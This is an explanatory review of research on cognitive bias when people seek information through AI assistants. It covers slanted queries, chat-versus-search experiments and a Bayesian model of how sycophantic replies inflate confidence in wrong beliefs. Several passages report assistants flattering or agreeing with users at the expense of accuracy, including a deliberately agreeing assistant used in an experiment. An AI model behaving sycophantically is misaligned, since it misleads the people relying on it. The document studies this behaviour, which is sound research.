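# Cognitive Bias in Information Seeking with AI Assistants: Detection, Mitigation and Measurement

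## What is the problem, and who set out to study it?

Cognitive biases in information seeking are systematic errors of judgement that affect what people look for, which sources they read and what they conclude. Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science behind search engines, have studied them since the 2000s, mostly by observing how people use a page of links. Many people now look for information by asking an assistant, a conversational AI system such as ChatGPT that replies in prose, with or without searching the web. The assistant picks and weighs sources, which used to be the searcher's job, and it works from the searcher's own wording. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, therefore ask whether assistants strengthen old biases, whether a system could detect a bias, and how it could respond.

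A person who asks an assistant "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" is using a question that assumes an answer and asks only for reasons. "How efficient is renewable energy?" doesn't make that assumption, though much the same facts bear on both questions. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), who give the first question as an example, suggest that a belief can shape a search in this way before the search returns any documents. It is hard to write a question with no slant, and even their own alternative, "What are the efficiencies of renewable energy?", arguably leans a little the other way because it assumes that there are some.

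A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning. "Systematic" means that the errors lean in one direction, so they do not cancel out over many people or occasions. For the standard, Azzopardi (2021), in *Cognitive Biases in Search*, points to models of rational choice such as probability theory. He gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost 110 cents together, where the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120. The right answer is five cents, and only 52% of the participants in a study he cites gave it. Arithmetic provides the standard for this puzzle, but there is no standard as firm for the question about renewable energy. A slanted question is a reason to suspect bias but does not prove it, since the person asking might be an engineer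 who has just read a report on turbine losses.

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, a simple rule that saves effort and usually works. Clicking the top search result is one, and it works because search engines put the most relevant pages first. Azzopardi reports that people click top results less often when experimenters make those results less relevant. Bias appears when someone applies a shortcut in a situation it does not fit. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much to emphasize the errors heuristics cause or the good decisions they produce. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the field in the 1970s, documented the errors, while Gerd Gigerenzer and others stress that shortcuts lead to good decisions most of the time. If Gigerenzer's camp is right about a particular shortcut, an assistant that talks users out of it makes them work harder and may leave them no better informed.

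### Where a bias can enter

**Forming the question.** Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. It can shape how people word a question, leading them to look only for supporting cases. Azzopardi's review covers several studies of health searches in which people tended to ask whether a treatment works ("Does aloe vera cure cancer?") and hardly ever whether it fails. He adds that years of practice have taught people that search engines match keywords and handle the word "not" badly, so they may word questions positively because that gets results. Assistants handle whole sentences well, so this reason should matter less with them, though people may keep the habit. The aloe vera question can still be answered with a no, whereas "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" assumes that renewable energy is inefficient.

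**Retrieval.** An assistant that searches the web uses a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece by predicting how it continues, to turn the user's message into one or more search queries. A search engine returns passages from web pages. The software adds those passages to the model's input, together with the user's message and the conversation so far, and the model writes its reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In symbols, the model draws a reply y from a probability distribution p(y | q, h, D), where q is the question, h the earlier conversation and D the set of retrieved passages, which itself depends on q and h. The wording of the question therefore influences both which passages come back and what the model writes about them. When a search engine simply shows a page of links, the wording influences only which results come back. When an assistant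 answers without searching, its reply depends on the question, the conversation and what the model learned in training.

A query built around the word "inefficient" tends to match pages that argue for inefficiency. Web content is also skewed, so even a neutral question can bring back a lopsided set of passages. Azzopardi notes that in health, up to 80% of top-ranked documents favour the answer that a treatment helps.

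A page of links shows titles, publishers and disagreements, and the reader decides what to open. When an assistant writes a summary instead, the model chooses which passages to use, their order, and how firmly to state what they contain before the user sees anything. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, describes two pressures that push the summary towards the user's premise. First, the model works by predicting text, and a reply that accepts the premise is often the most natural continuation of a question that asserts it. Second, developers later adjust the model towards replies that people prefer, which may make it slow to contradict them. Du supports this account with argument and some anecdotes, but no experiment. He calls the result confirmation bias in the chatbot, which could be confused with the human kind. The usual name for an assistant's tendency to agree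 with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is sycophancy. Du also points out that a reply with no false sentences can still do harm by leaving out the counterarguments.

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused only by how the same information or choice is worded. In the classic experiment, researchers asked people to choose between medical treatments and described the results either as lives saved or as deaths. Similarly, we can say that a typical solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, or that it fails to use about four fifths. Both statements are true, but the second fits the question about inefficiency.

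Anchoring is the pull of a first number, answer or impression on later judgements. An order effect is a change in judgement caused only by the order in which the same information is presented. The effect is called primacy when early items have more influence and recency when later ones do. Anchoring and primacy often occur together, and Azzopardi warns that researchers conflate them. A single number can act as an anchor, but an experimenter has to show the same items in different orders to find an order effect. The evidence from search engines is mixed. Lau and Coiera found in 2007 that the first result had the most influence on people's answers to health questions, while Abualsaud and Smucker found the reverse in 2019. If position does matter in a written answer, a reply that begins with four causes of inefficiency and ends with its caveats will leave a different impression from the same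 paragraphs in reverse order.

Selective exposure is choosing information that agrees with one's views over information that does not. In an election study by Knobloch-Westerwick and colleagues, which Azzopardi's review also covers, people spent less time on articles that contradicted their views, and those who spent more time on articles they agreed with came away with firmer opinions. Kattenbeck and Elsweiler expected people to rate search results as less credible when the results contradicted their views, but found that prior belief made little difference to the ratings. When an assistant provides a single summary, people have little to choose between, and much of the selection happens through the questions they ask.

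Ji and colleagues suggest that people accept a welcome reply as it stands and rephrase the question after an unwelcome one. They add that a user may ask again because they think an unwelcome answer is a malfunction, or may ask for a shorter version that loses half of the argument. Each turn in a conversation also becomes part of the input for the next, so later turns can build on a premise that went unnoticed in the first reply. Du expects contrary replies to become less likely as the conversation continues.

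Older search experiments found conflicting effects at this stage when people saw information that contradicted their beliefs. In one that Azzopardi describes, researchers rigged the search results to contradict what participants believed. The participants issued more queries and searched for longer, trying to find support, and repeated exposure to the other view tended to change their minds. Pothirattanachaikul and colleagues put contrary answers in a "People also asked" box to try to reduce confirmation bias. Their participants issued fewer queries, opened fewer documents and gave up sooner.

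People often stop at the first answer that seems good enough, which economists call satisficing. This is sensible for a question like "Who invented Java?" But in health searches, according to Azzopardi, people who issued more queries and inspected more results gave more accurate answers. A fluent summary makes it natural to stop after a single turn. If the person who asked about renewable energy stopped there, they would leave with good reasons for a claim that nobody had examined.

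### How a research agenda formed

Exchanges of this kind are now common. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew Research Center survey of June 2026 in which about half of US adults said they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about four in ten said they use them to search for information. Fewer use them for weighty questions such as those about elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of US adults consult chatbots about the elections, and that most of those had asked about candidates or issues. That 8% is some 20 million people. The survey reached 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, according to Fingerlakes1.com's report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). A few people also want help deciding how to vote, according to NPR's *People are asking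 ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August, only 20% of US adults said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

The research began with search engines. Azzopardi gathered thirty-five studies that had tested for specific biases and two qualitative studies, and drew more than forty findings from them. He sorted the studies by subject and by the part of the search they concerned: writing queries, examining result lists, judging single results, or feeling satisfied at the end. He also criticized the evidence, because many of the experiments used questions in which the participants had no stake. Epstein and Robertson had reported in 2015 that the order of search results could shift people's preference between candidates by roughly 20%, but their participants were choosing in another country's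 election and could not run their own searches. People with a personal stake in the answer, such as those who have just learned that they have diabetes, will search harder.

Azzopardi also doubted the standards researchers had used to score people as biased. In several health experiments, the correct answer to "Does cinnamon help diabetes?" was no, because reviews of clinical trials had found no effect. But a participant who answered yes might have meant that cinnamon can replace sugar. He asked whether researchers who go looking for bias suffer from confirmation bias themselves. He therefore wanted studies of how several biases combine or cancel out, the benefits of mental shortcuts, and behaviour in realistic conditions. He also worried that experimenters had found it easier to lead searchers into error than to correct them. Lau and Coiera, for instance, designed search interfaces that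 reduced order effects somewhat but did not reduce anchoring.

A year later a group working on AI came to the subject from the other side. Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, complained that AI systems largely ignore the biases of the people who use them. Of the roughly 200 biases in the literature they picked twenty, four for each of five stages of human thought: how information is presented, how people interpret it, what value they attach to it, what they recall and how they decide. They gave AI three possible parts to play, as something that people perceive and react to, as a helper in their decisions, or as an observer that models their behaviour and gives feedback. And they asked for work in three areas:

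- whether people show the same biases towards machines as towards other people, and how designers should take account of them;
- whether human shortcuts could help machine-learning systems to learn from less data;
- how to model biases computationally, ideally in one framework that recognises them from behaviour in any task.

The third request is the most ambitious. In the proposal's example, Sam believes in a dietary supplement, reads articles that praise it and ignores the rest. Gulati and colleagues propose that an algorithm compare what Sam reads with what is available online, detect the confirmation bias, and recommend more varied and better-supported material. The comparison is essential because even a reader with no leaning would see mostly praise if most pages about the supplement were favourable, which is likely given Azzopardi's figure for health content. Oddly, confirmation bias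 is not among the twenty biases that Gulati and colleagues select. They report no trial of such a system, and they concede that telling people about their biases is generally not enough to reduce them.

Conversational systems became a central concern in 2024. Liu and Azzopardi (2024), in *Search under Uncertainty*, planned a full-day tutorial for information-retrieval researchers, with the last session on generative AI. They were concerned that replies tailored to a user may trigger and reinforce the user's existing biases, and that human and system biases may strengthen each other. Participants were to design their own user studies of these effects.

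Ji and colleagues studied spoken conversational search, where people ask questions aloud and hear the answers. Listeners cannot skim, compare two passages or easily go back, so the first few sentences may carry more weight than they would on a screen. Research on bias in web search had relied on clicks, reading times and eye-tracking, but a voice exchange provides none of these in a useful form. They found almost no work on cognitive bias in voice search. They asked how biases show at each stage of a spoken search, whether a system's clarifying questions reinforce users' beliefs, what effect the tone and speed of either the user's or the system's voice has, and whether changes to content could limit the harm. To study these questions, they looked to transcripts, memory tests and physiological sensing. They also warned that a system that alters content in real time in response to such signals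 might infringe a person's freedom of thought.

Written chat shares part of this difficulty, since a single summary produces few clicks to analyse. But people who write full sentences reveal more about their assumptions than people who type two keywords, which makes up for some of the missing click data.

Up to this point, most researchers had treated the user's bias and the system's bias as separate problems. In *Beyond Isolation*, von Felten (2025) argued for studying them together and called their interaction "compound human-AI bias". The two biases may amplify or reduce each other, and experiments by Glickman and Sharot, which von Felten cites, offer some support for both outcomes. In those experiments, a generative AI system that over-represented white men as financial managers made users' own judgements more biased, while accurate advice improved judgement.

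His own example provides much less evidence. He asked ChatGPT, then running the since superseded GPT-4-turbo, whether the political right was destroying democracy, adding "am I right?", and then asked the same about the left. The reply about the right listed specific charges, such as restrictions on voting, before it gave the other side's view. The reply about the left named no charges and asked what the user had in mind. One pair of replies isn't enough to distinguish a consistent lean from ordinary variation between runs, and von Felten presents it only as an example. But changing one word, holding everything else fixed and comparing the replies is a sound method, preferably repeated a few hundred times. He called for a catalogue of the biases that occur when people work with AI, a remedy matched to each, experiments to test the remedies, repeated revision based on how human and machine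 biases interact, and finally a framework with concrete guidelines for designers.

*Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* (Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent statement of the agenda. It proposes a workshop at CHI, the main annual conference in HCI, which met in Barcelona in April 2026. The workshop was planned as a 90-minute session for 25 to 35 participants, following earlier workshops on related subjects at CHI, at a sister conference and at the Dagstuhl research centre in Germany. Its subject is wider than search, because the organisers want people's trust in an AI system to match what the system can do, in medicine and hiring as much as in conversation. Someone looking for information might trust the system too much and accept a summary without question, or trust it too little and reject a sound answer because it is unwelcome.

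The first of the workshop's three themes is mapping where in an exchange biases arise, how they differ between structured decision aids and open conversation, and which of them lead people to rely on AI too much or too little. The second is design. Possible interventions include delaying the AI's answer, well-timed cues, and nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that steer behaviour without removing options. The organisers share the view that biases are features of human thought rather than defects, so they also ask when designers should make use of them. They cite work by Danry and colleagues, who found that explanations phrased as questions helped people spot faulty logic. But biases mostly operate without people's awareness, and the organisers acknowledge that a system that exploits one, even for the user's benefit, may take away some of the user's control.

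The third theme is methods, and the other two depend on it. Pareek and colleagues ask which measures could capture the effect of a bias on trust, in the laboratory or in daily use, and what existing studies miss. Citing a 2025 scoping review of the field, they observe that HCI has no common standard for studying cognitive biases. Without one, two research teams can both report confirmation bias even though one counted one-sided queries and the other timed how long people read.

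## Do people search more one-sidedly when they chat than when they use a search engine?

People searched more one-sidedly with chat assistants than with a search engine in the one experiment that seems to have measured this directly. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) counted how many of each person's questions leaned towards what that person already believed, and found about half a question more per person with chat assistants. Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. Most later experiments have instead compared what people learn from the two tools, with mixed results.

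### Counting one-sided questions

Sharma and colleagues recruited 115 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person got one of three contested topics: universal health care, student debt cancellation, or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants first gave their position on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to lean one way. They then researched the topic for a short essay, making at least three queries. Forty used a search engine, 38 used a chat assistant, and 37 used the same assistant with links to its sources. The assistant ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

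All three systems used the same closed collection of 47 documents per topic, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. The search engine listed titles with the first 200 characters of each article. The assistant retrieved passages and summarised them, under instructions to stay neutral. On average, participants rated the systems as unbiased.

The measure is confirmatory querying, the share of a person's queries that favour their prior view minus the share that oppose it. A supporter of sanctuary cities who asks three questions about the benefits of funding them and two about the drawbacks scores 3/5 − 2/5, or 20%. Neutral queries count only towards the total, so one favourable question and two neutral ones give 33%. Two researchers, who did not know which system a query came from, each classified a fifth of the 391 queries. They agreed almost completely, and one of them classified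 the rest.

The average score was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the plain assistant and 16.2% with the assistant that gave links. People made an average of 3.15 queries with the search engine and about 3.5 with either assistant. So, on average, web searchers made about 0.05 more favourable queries than opposing ones, and chat users made about 0.55 more. We would see this difference of about half a query per person if every second chat user replaced one neutral query with a favourable one.

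Most questions took neither side. Sharma and colleagues report that about 20% of queries agreed with the person's view and 5% opposed it, which leaves three quarters that did neither. (The difference between the two figures is exactly the plain assistant's score, so they may describe only that group.)

With about 40 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. The reported means and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 22 percentage points for the difference between the plain assistant and the search engine, which is between a fifth and three quarters of a query. Sharma and colleagues tested six outcomes but corrected only for comparing pairs of groups within each outcome. Under a strict correction for six tests, the result for queries (p = 0.011) would narrowly miss the threshold of 0.008. The result is decent evidence for a first experiment, but it needed to be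 replicated.

The extra half question had little visible effect on opinions. Attitudes barely moved in any group, and the essays leaned towards the writers' prior views by about 35 percentage points whichever tool they had used. But the groups reacted differently when Sharma and colleagues showed them two new articles after the search, one on each side. On a five-point scale, web searchers agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the opposing one. For chat users the gap was 1.8 to 1.9 points.

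Sharma and colleagues treat this as a sign of polarisation, which is hard to reconcile with participants' unchanged attitudes. Perhaps the web searchers had just opened several full articles from both sides and so were more willing to see merit in another. Participants did not rate the two articles before searching, so the comparison also depends on whether random assignment made the three fairly small groups similar.

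### Does chat create the slant or reveal it?

People tend to write more to an assistant than to a search engine, which leaves more room for opinion. A coder couldn't classify the search query "sanctuary cities federal funding" as favourable or opposed, but the same person might send an assistant two full sentences that include an opinion. One chat user in the experiment called American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking a question. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these longer messages may partly explain their result. They also suggest that people treat the exchange as a social one, in which it is normal to voice opinions and adopt the other party's way of speaking.

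If wordiness is the whole explanation, chat users are no more biased than web searchers, and the measure partly reflects how much people say about themselves. The other outcomes fit this explanation fairly well. Essays and attitudes did not differ, and web searchers opened 4.48 articles on their own side and 3.28 on the other. That difference is 15% of those clicks, almost the same as the chat users' score for queries, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the click figure leaves out neutral articles. Still, web searchers seem to have typed neutral keywords and then favored their own side when choosing from the results, which a count of queries would not show.

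Chat users had no page of results to choose from. They spent an average of 117 seconds reading replies that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading replies that did not, though the times varied greatly from person to person. Links to sources made no difference to their queries, probably because people clicked fewer than one link every two sessions.

The search engine may also have led people to use keywords. It found documents by comparing how words sound, whereas the assistant looked for passages with a similar meaning. A long question would probably have worked badly in the search engine, so the experiment changed the quality of the search along with the interface.

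Even if chatting only reveals a slant people already have, that slant can still do harm, because the wording of a message affects both what an assistant retrieves and how it replies. In this experiment, the neutral instructions and balanced documents seem to have kept most of the slant out of the essays, but an assistant on the open web may have neither.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having people type either keywords or full sentences into either a search engine or an assistant. If full sentences are more one-sided than keywords, and equally so in both tools, chat only makes an existing leaning visible. If queries to the assistant are more one-sided even when people type keywords, something about the conversation itself is making people search more one-sidedly.

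### When the assistant takes a side

In their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues kept the chat interface but varied whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with the user's stated position. The agreeing version retrieved only neutral documents and documents on the user's side, and was instructed to lean the same way. The disagreeing version did the same for the opposing side. The researchers reused the 75 chat users from the first experiment as the neutral group and added 148 new people, for a total of 223. Because the neutral group took part earlier, the comparison between agreeing and disagreeing assistants is the cleanest.

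The table combines the two experiments. "Essay lean" is the share of sentences that favour the writer's prior view minus the share that oppose it. Attitude change is positive when people moved further in the direction they already leaned. The last column is the difference in agreement with the two articles.

| System | People | Confirmatory querying | Essay lean | Attitude change (6-point scale) | Article gap (5-point scale) |
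|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 40 | 1.5% | 35.4% | +0.03 | 0.80 |
| Neutral assistant | 38 | 15.0% | 34.8% | +0.08 | 1.79 |
| Neutral assistant with links | 37 | 16.2% | 34.8% | −0.08 | 1.89 |
| Agreeing assistant | 73 | 42.9% | 51.7% | +0.27 | 2.44 |
| Disagreeing assistant | 75 | 12.3% | 15.6% | +0.08 | 1.51 |

Confirmatory querying was 15.6% in the two neutral groups combined and 42.9% with the agreeing assistant, a difference of about one query per person. Wordiness can't explain the difference, because everyone was chatting.

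Follow-up questions about whatever people had just read do not fully explain this result. The agreeing assistant did give them only one side to follow up, and one participant, apparently taking up an offer, wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. But if people simply followed the assistant, the disagreeing version should have pushed the score well below zero. It stayed at 12.3%, hardly different from neutral, so people followed the assistant when it agreed with them and otherwise kept to their own line of questioning.

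Yet the disagreeing assistant did affect the essays, whose lean fell from about 35% to 16%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). These people kept asking the same kind of question, but they received different material and used it. What the assistant says can therefore matter a good deal even when the queries do not change, so any study that measures queries alone calls for caution.

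Participants noticed when the assistant disagreed with them but did not reliably notice when it agreed. Their bias ratings for the agreeing version were statistically indistinguishable from those for the neutral version. Agreement can also make people surer of a wrong belief, as discussed in the next section.

The manipulation was strong, since few ordinary assistants would drop every document from the opposing side. Even Sharma and colleagues had to tone down an earlier version because it repeated opinions instead of answering, and pilot users lost interest. The 42.9% is better read as what a deliberately partisan assistant can do than as an estimate for a commercial one.

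### Slanted queries in search engines

Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that some people do put slanted queries to search engines, despite the near-zero score for web searchers. Their paper, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, covers 21 studies with 9,906 participants, and most of the studies concern everyday subjects such as the health effects of caffeine. In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a search term for each. The share of terms that a research assistant judged to be slanted in either direction ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus.

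The slant of people's searches correlated only weakly with their beliefs (0.13 to 0.24), so beliefs explained 2% to 6% of the variation in wording. Web searchers can therefore write slanted terms fairly often and still score close to zero on confirmatory querying, because many of the slants go against their own views. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Most of the slant was apparently unintended, since only 8% of these people said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and the correlation remained when that 8% was excluded.

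Leung and Urminsky then tested whether the wording of a search affects beliefs. They randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and asked for their opinion afterwards. On all six topics, opinions differed in the direction of the assigned phrase. To check whether the phrase itself caused the difference, they showed everyone the same balanced page of results but led them to believe it came from a slanted search. The difference disappeared, so the search results had caused it.

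They repeated the test with replies from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, which allows a rough comparison of the two tools using the standardised difference (d), the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For nuclear energy, d was 1.39 with Google and 0.50 with ChatGPT. For gas prices it was 0.54 and 0.53, and for crime rates 0.29 and 0.53, so neither tool was consistently worse. The ChatGPT replies shifted people's views even though the replies acknowledged the other side. However, participants only read a ready-made reply and could not ask follow-up questions, so this was a test of summaries more than of conversation.

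An early version of Microsoft's Bing with GPT-4 sometimes broadened a query without being asked, for example by turning "nuclear energy is good" into a search for pros and cons. It did not do so consistently, and Leung and Urminsky found that slanted queries about caffeine led to different beliefs with Bing too.

In a study of 751 people who looked up caffeine on Google, the slant of their own search terms explained little of why they kept their beliefs. Each extra point of belief before the search went with 0.64 extra points afterwards, and this fell to 0.55 when everyone had to use the same balanced search term. The slant of people's own terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7%. Assigned search terms produce much larger effects because everyone in a group gets a fully slanted query, whereas most people write a neutral one when they choose for themselves.

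Assigning people a one-sided search can affect their behaviour, though. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

### Would broader results help?

Leaving the correction to users did not work well. In a small study of 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs. In a larger study, Leung and Urminsky asked people to imagine, before searching, how the opposite search term might change their view. This roughly halved the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on the belief scale.

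Changing the search results was more successful. In one study, 770 people wrote their own search terms about age and thinking ability. A custom search engine showed half of them the ordinary Google results for their term and the other half a mixture of positive and negative perspectives. Those who saw the mixture then had a more favourable view of older people's abilities (3.88 against 3.28). In a smaller test on caffeine, the search engine alternated results for the person's own term with results for a balanced term, and average beliefs also shifted.

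The chatbot version, with 793 people, is the closest to current assistants. One chatbot was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer to the person's question about age and mental ability, and the other to give a balanced view with several perspectives, both within about 250 words. The average belief was 3.40 after the first kind of reply and 3.98 after the second. People found the balanced replies just as useful and relevant.

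These results show that broader answers change what people believe, but it is less clear whether the new beliefs are better, because the studies compared average opinions without scoring them against a correct answer. If research mostly finds that some mental abilities decline with age, a reply that gives equal room to both sides could leave readers too optimistic. Leung and Urminsky warn that broadening a search can expose some people to misinformation they would otherwise have missed, and that it may help less on political topics where people resist changing their minds. They chose age as a topic because of the debate over President Biden, but kept his name out of the study to avoid partisan reactions.

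### What people learn from each tool

One-sided searching matters mainly if it leaves people knowing less about the other side. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They asked 194 people to research one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a live web search engine or a chatbot running a newer model, GPT-5 mini. Before and after the research, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position.

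Web searchers produced an average of 2.58 new arguments and chat users 2.77. Web searchers averaged 2.85 for critical reasoning and chat users 2.82, on a scale from 0 to 4 that rewarded coherent explanations covering more than one perspective. Neither difference is close to significant. Chat users spent longer with their tool, about eight minutes compared with five and a half.

The study by Yu and colleagues has some weak points. The researchers had planned to compare the number of arguments people gave before and after, but most people did not repeat their earlier ones, so the researchers counted new arguments instead. GPT-5 mini did most of the scoring, though it agreed closely with a researcher on a sample of 20 responses. Also, someone who has already heard the case for and against a long-debated topic such as school uniforms will learn few new arguments from any tool.

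This null result is compatible with the half-question gap, because Yu and colleagues counted the arguments participants learned and did not classify the stance of their queries. A chat user in their study could have asked slanted questions and still received both sides in the reply. Attitude change is the only outcome that both experiments measured, and in both it was about the same with chat as with search. About two thirds of the participants in the newer study kept exactly the attitude they started with, whichever tool they used.

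The size of the studies also limits what they could find. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups of n people each, with the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, the smallest standardised difference a study can detect is about

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

With 40 people per group, the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 0.6 or larger. It found differences in confirmatory querying of 0.76 and 0.60, so it was just large enough to detect them. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, because they would have missed smaller ones. The newer study, with 97 or so people per group, could reliably detect differences of about 0.4, or slightly more under the stricter threshold that Yu and colleagues set, but it could easily miss a difference of 0.2.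 Its averages are compatible with chat users learning anything from 0.4 fewer arguments than web searchers to 0.8 more.

Larger trials on political knowledge had similar results. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, describe a series of randomised trials by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) around the 2024 British election, with 2,858 participants in total. Using conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet themselves. AISI notes that the trials were limited to one country, one election, a handful of models and short sessions. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two nationally representative survey experiments in the United States, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people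 with no help, but not substantively more or less than people who used Google.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Across seven experiments with 10,462 participants, they found that people who learned about a topic from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who used web links. They examined both what participants said about their own learning and the advice participants wrote afterwards. In one experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from rated advice based on chat as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web links, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

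PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google Search* describes two experiments that address the possibility that the chatbot supplied poorer material. One gave both groups the same facts. The other kept everyone on Google and compared ordinary links with Google's AI summaries. The summaries still led to shallower knowledge. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that adding web links to ChatGPT's answers did not remove the effect either, and that only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in that test clicked on any.

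Melumad and Yun attribute the loss to summaries sparing people the work of gathering and combining sources, which leaves them with a shallower understanding of those sources. This problem is separate from one-sidedness, since even a perfectly balanced summary could leave someone unable to say much about either side of a debate. The explanation also helps to reconcile the findings, because listing arguments or answering questions about political facts is less demanding than writing a page of original advice. But it doesn't explain why Yu and colleagues' chat users reported learning about as much as web searchers (3.85 and 3.88 out of 5), whereas Melumad and Yun's chat users reported knowing less. The familiar topics, the newer model or the much smaller sample may be the reason.

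### What a replication would need

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) provides the most relevant new evidence on how widely people search. In its experiment, people looked for live events with conventional filters, a chat assistant, or both. Chat alone made the search longer and the outcome worse, while adding chat to filters did almost no harm. With chat alone, people tended to see only the part of the catalogue they already had in mind, because a blank text box didn't show them what else was there. The same could happen with arguments. A person who has never heard the best case against their view can't ask for it by name, but might come across it in a list of titles. However, the experiment didn't involve political opinions, so it lends support to this mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it is on contested topics.

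Chat users generally search less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises several earlier comparisons in which they needed fewer queries or visited fewer outside websites and performed about as well. Fewer visits mean fewer chances to see an opposing view, unless the AI's summary includes one. Results may be better outside the laboratory. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that generative search diversified readers' collective attention in a field experiment at *The Washington Post*.

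A direct replication would not be expensive. Half of the original effect is a standardised difference of about 0.34, and detecting it would require about 136 people per group by the formula above. It may be cheaper to start with the data from Yu and colleagues, who logged every query and prompt and recorded each person's attitude beforehand. Someone could classify those queries by stance and calculate confirmatory querying for a search engine and a recent model without recruiting anyone.

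## How does an agreeable answer make a wrong belief more confident?

An agreeable assistant can make people surer of a wrong belief by supplying only evidence that fits it. This can happen even to people who reason well, if they assume the evidence is a fair sample. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) derives the effect for an ideal reasoner and tests for it in an experiment with 557 people. Other experiments, on political opinions, personal quarrels and medical guesses, also found that agreement makes people more confident, but their results differ on what happens when the assistant disagrees.

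### Examples made to fit a guess

The ideal reasoner in the model follows Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a user has seen one example, x₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability p(h | x₀). When a second example x₁ arrives, the new probability is

p(h | x₀, x₁) ∝ p(x₁ | h) × p(h | x₀)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the user rescales the results so that they add up to one. A hypothesis gains ground if it made the new example likely and loses ground if it made it unlikely.

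The user now picks a hypothesis, h*, and tells the assistant about it. In the model, the chance of picking a hypothesis equals the probability the user gives it. An unbiased assistant ignores h* and draws its next example from the world, that is, from p(x | truth). After n such examples, the logarithm of the user's belief in any hypothesis h is, apart from a constant that is the same for all of them,

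log p(h | x₀) + log p(x₁ | h) + … + log p(xₙ | h)

The first term stays fixed while the rest keeps growing, so the evidence eventually outweighs the user's initial belief. The user comes to favor the hypothesis that best predicts the examples. If the true hypothesis is among the candidates, the user becomes almost certain of it.

A sycophantic assistant instead draws its examples from p(x | h*). The user doesn't know this and keeps applying Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule still favors the hypothesis that best predicts the examples, but that is now h*, because the assistant made the examples to fit it. The user chose h* from x₀ alone and has learned nothing about the world since.

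A user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. The user considers two rules equally likely, "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers". The second is correct, but the user suggests the first, and the assistant offers 8-10-12 as an example. If such an example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, because the broad rule allows ten times as many triples, the odds become 10 to 1 for the narrow rule. Ten is a reasonable figure because, using numbers up to 20, there are 8 triples of even numbers rising by two and 120 triples of different even numbers in ascending order. A second agreeable example raises the odds to 100 to 1, and a third raises them to 1,000 to 1, which is 99.9% confidence in the wrong rule.

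The user did the arithmetic correctly but was mistaken about where the examples came from. If someone were picking even numbers at random, three triples in a row that rose by exactly two would be a one-in-a-thousand coincidence. But the assistant would choose something to fit the guess whichever rule was true. A user who knew this would see that 8-10-12 was equally likely under either rule, and would leave the odds even. With an unbiased assistant, nine out of ten examples would break the narrow rule, and the chance of the user still believing it after three examples would be one in a thousand.

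The user in this model has no confirmation bias and no wish to be proved right. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a second model with a similar result, in which the user is also an ideal Bayesian. The user brings a hunch, the assistant affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the assistant also affirms. Good reasoning doesn't protect the user in either model, although in Batista and Griffiths's model it would if the user also knew how the assistant chose its examples.

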